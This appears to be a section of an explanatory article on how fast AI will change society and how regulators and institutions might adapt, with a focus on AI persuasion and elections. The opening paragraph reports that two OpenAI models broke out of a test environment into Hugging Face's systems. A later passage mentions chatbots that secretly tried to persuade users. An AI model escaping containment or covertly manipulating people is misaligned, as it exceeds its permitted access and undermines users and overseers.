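Regulators could ask companies to look for such problems in their own records. The EU's AI Office has told companies that studying how people use a model can be part of monitoring it after release, according to Uuk. Regulators would still rely on companies to report what they find. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

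### Three views of the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think societies will have time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organizations to use them. The last step is slow because people and organizations have to change how they do things, so they expect the main effects of AI to take decades. They note that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

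They also think most defenses against misuse belong outside the model. A model asked to write a business email lacks the information to determine whether the sender is a criminal, but an email filter can check where the message came from and where its links lead.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies less well to persuasion. Social networks took about five years from Facebook's launch to reach a third of American adults, while chatbots took about two from the release of ChatGPT. A voter can talk to a chatbot directly, without an intermediary filtering the exchange or any organization changing how it works. Yet people seldom talk to chatbots about elections, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that widespread access does not quickly change what people do.

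William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that the past is a poor guide because AI may soon do much of the world's research. They think this could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while human thought and institutions would not speed up to match. They compare it to living through the last hundred years of invention while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

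American regulators are legally required to give at least 15 days' notice of certain advisory meetings, which MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest may have delayed approval of a COVID-19 vaccine. If technology moved ten times as fast, a ten-year delay in adapting would span a century of change at today's pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend preparing institutions in advance and building AI tools that improve collective decisions, since some problems will arrive before AI is good enough to solve them.

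Their argument depends on research speeding up greatly, but faster research does not by itself give a persuader more of the public's attention. Chatbots that secretly tried to persuade people during everyday use had almost no effect over eight weeks. The evidence on persuasion therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor so far. But it comes from models that nobody had trained to persuade people over months or years, and a much more capable model might find new ways to hold people's attention.

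Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes tests for telling which view is right. One is whether audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm or harm grows faster than oversight. The Brennan Center's repeated tests are a small example with mixed results. One company had fixed a problem within months, while two others had become less careful.

A third approach avoids predicting the pace. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues assume that dangerous abilities will eventually spread to more and more developers. They recommend reducing the harm from a given ability by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them, or remedying the damage. For example, a law against impersonation might deter people from faking a recording of a candidate, and a newsroom that can check recordings quickly would limit the effect of a fake. Rerunning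 the election would remedy the damage, but it would be expensive and would also cancel honest votes.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an ability first appearing in a leading model and becoming available to almost everyone. For general ability, that buffer is now about three months for anyone who can run a large downloadable model. That is long enough to repeat a set of tests or update a detection tool, but not to pass most laws. Germany's NetzDG, which critics considered hasty, took about ten months to go from first draft to enforceable duties. Laws against AI persuasion therefore have to be in place before the models that make them necessary arrive, and they will last longer if they prohibit conduct, such as impersonating a candidate, rather than a particular technology.
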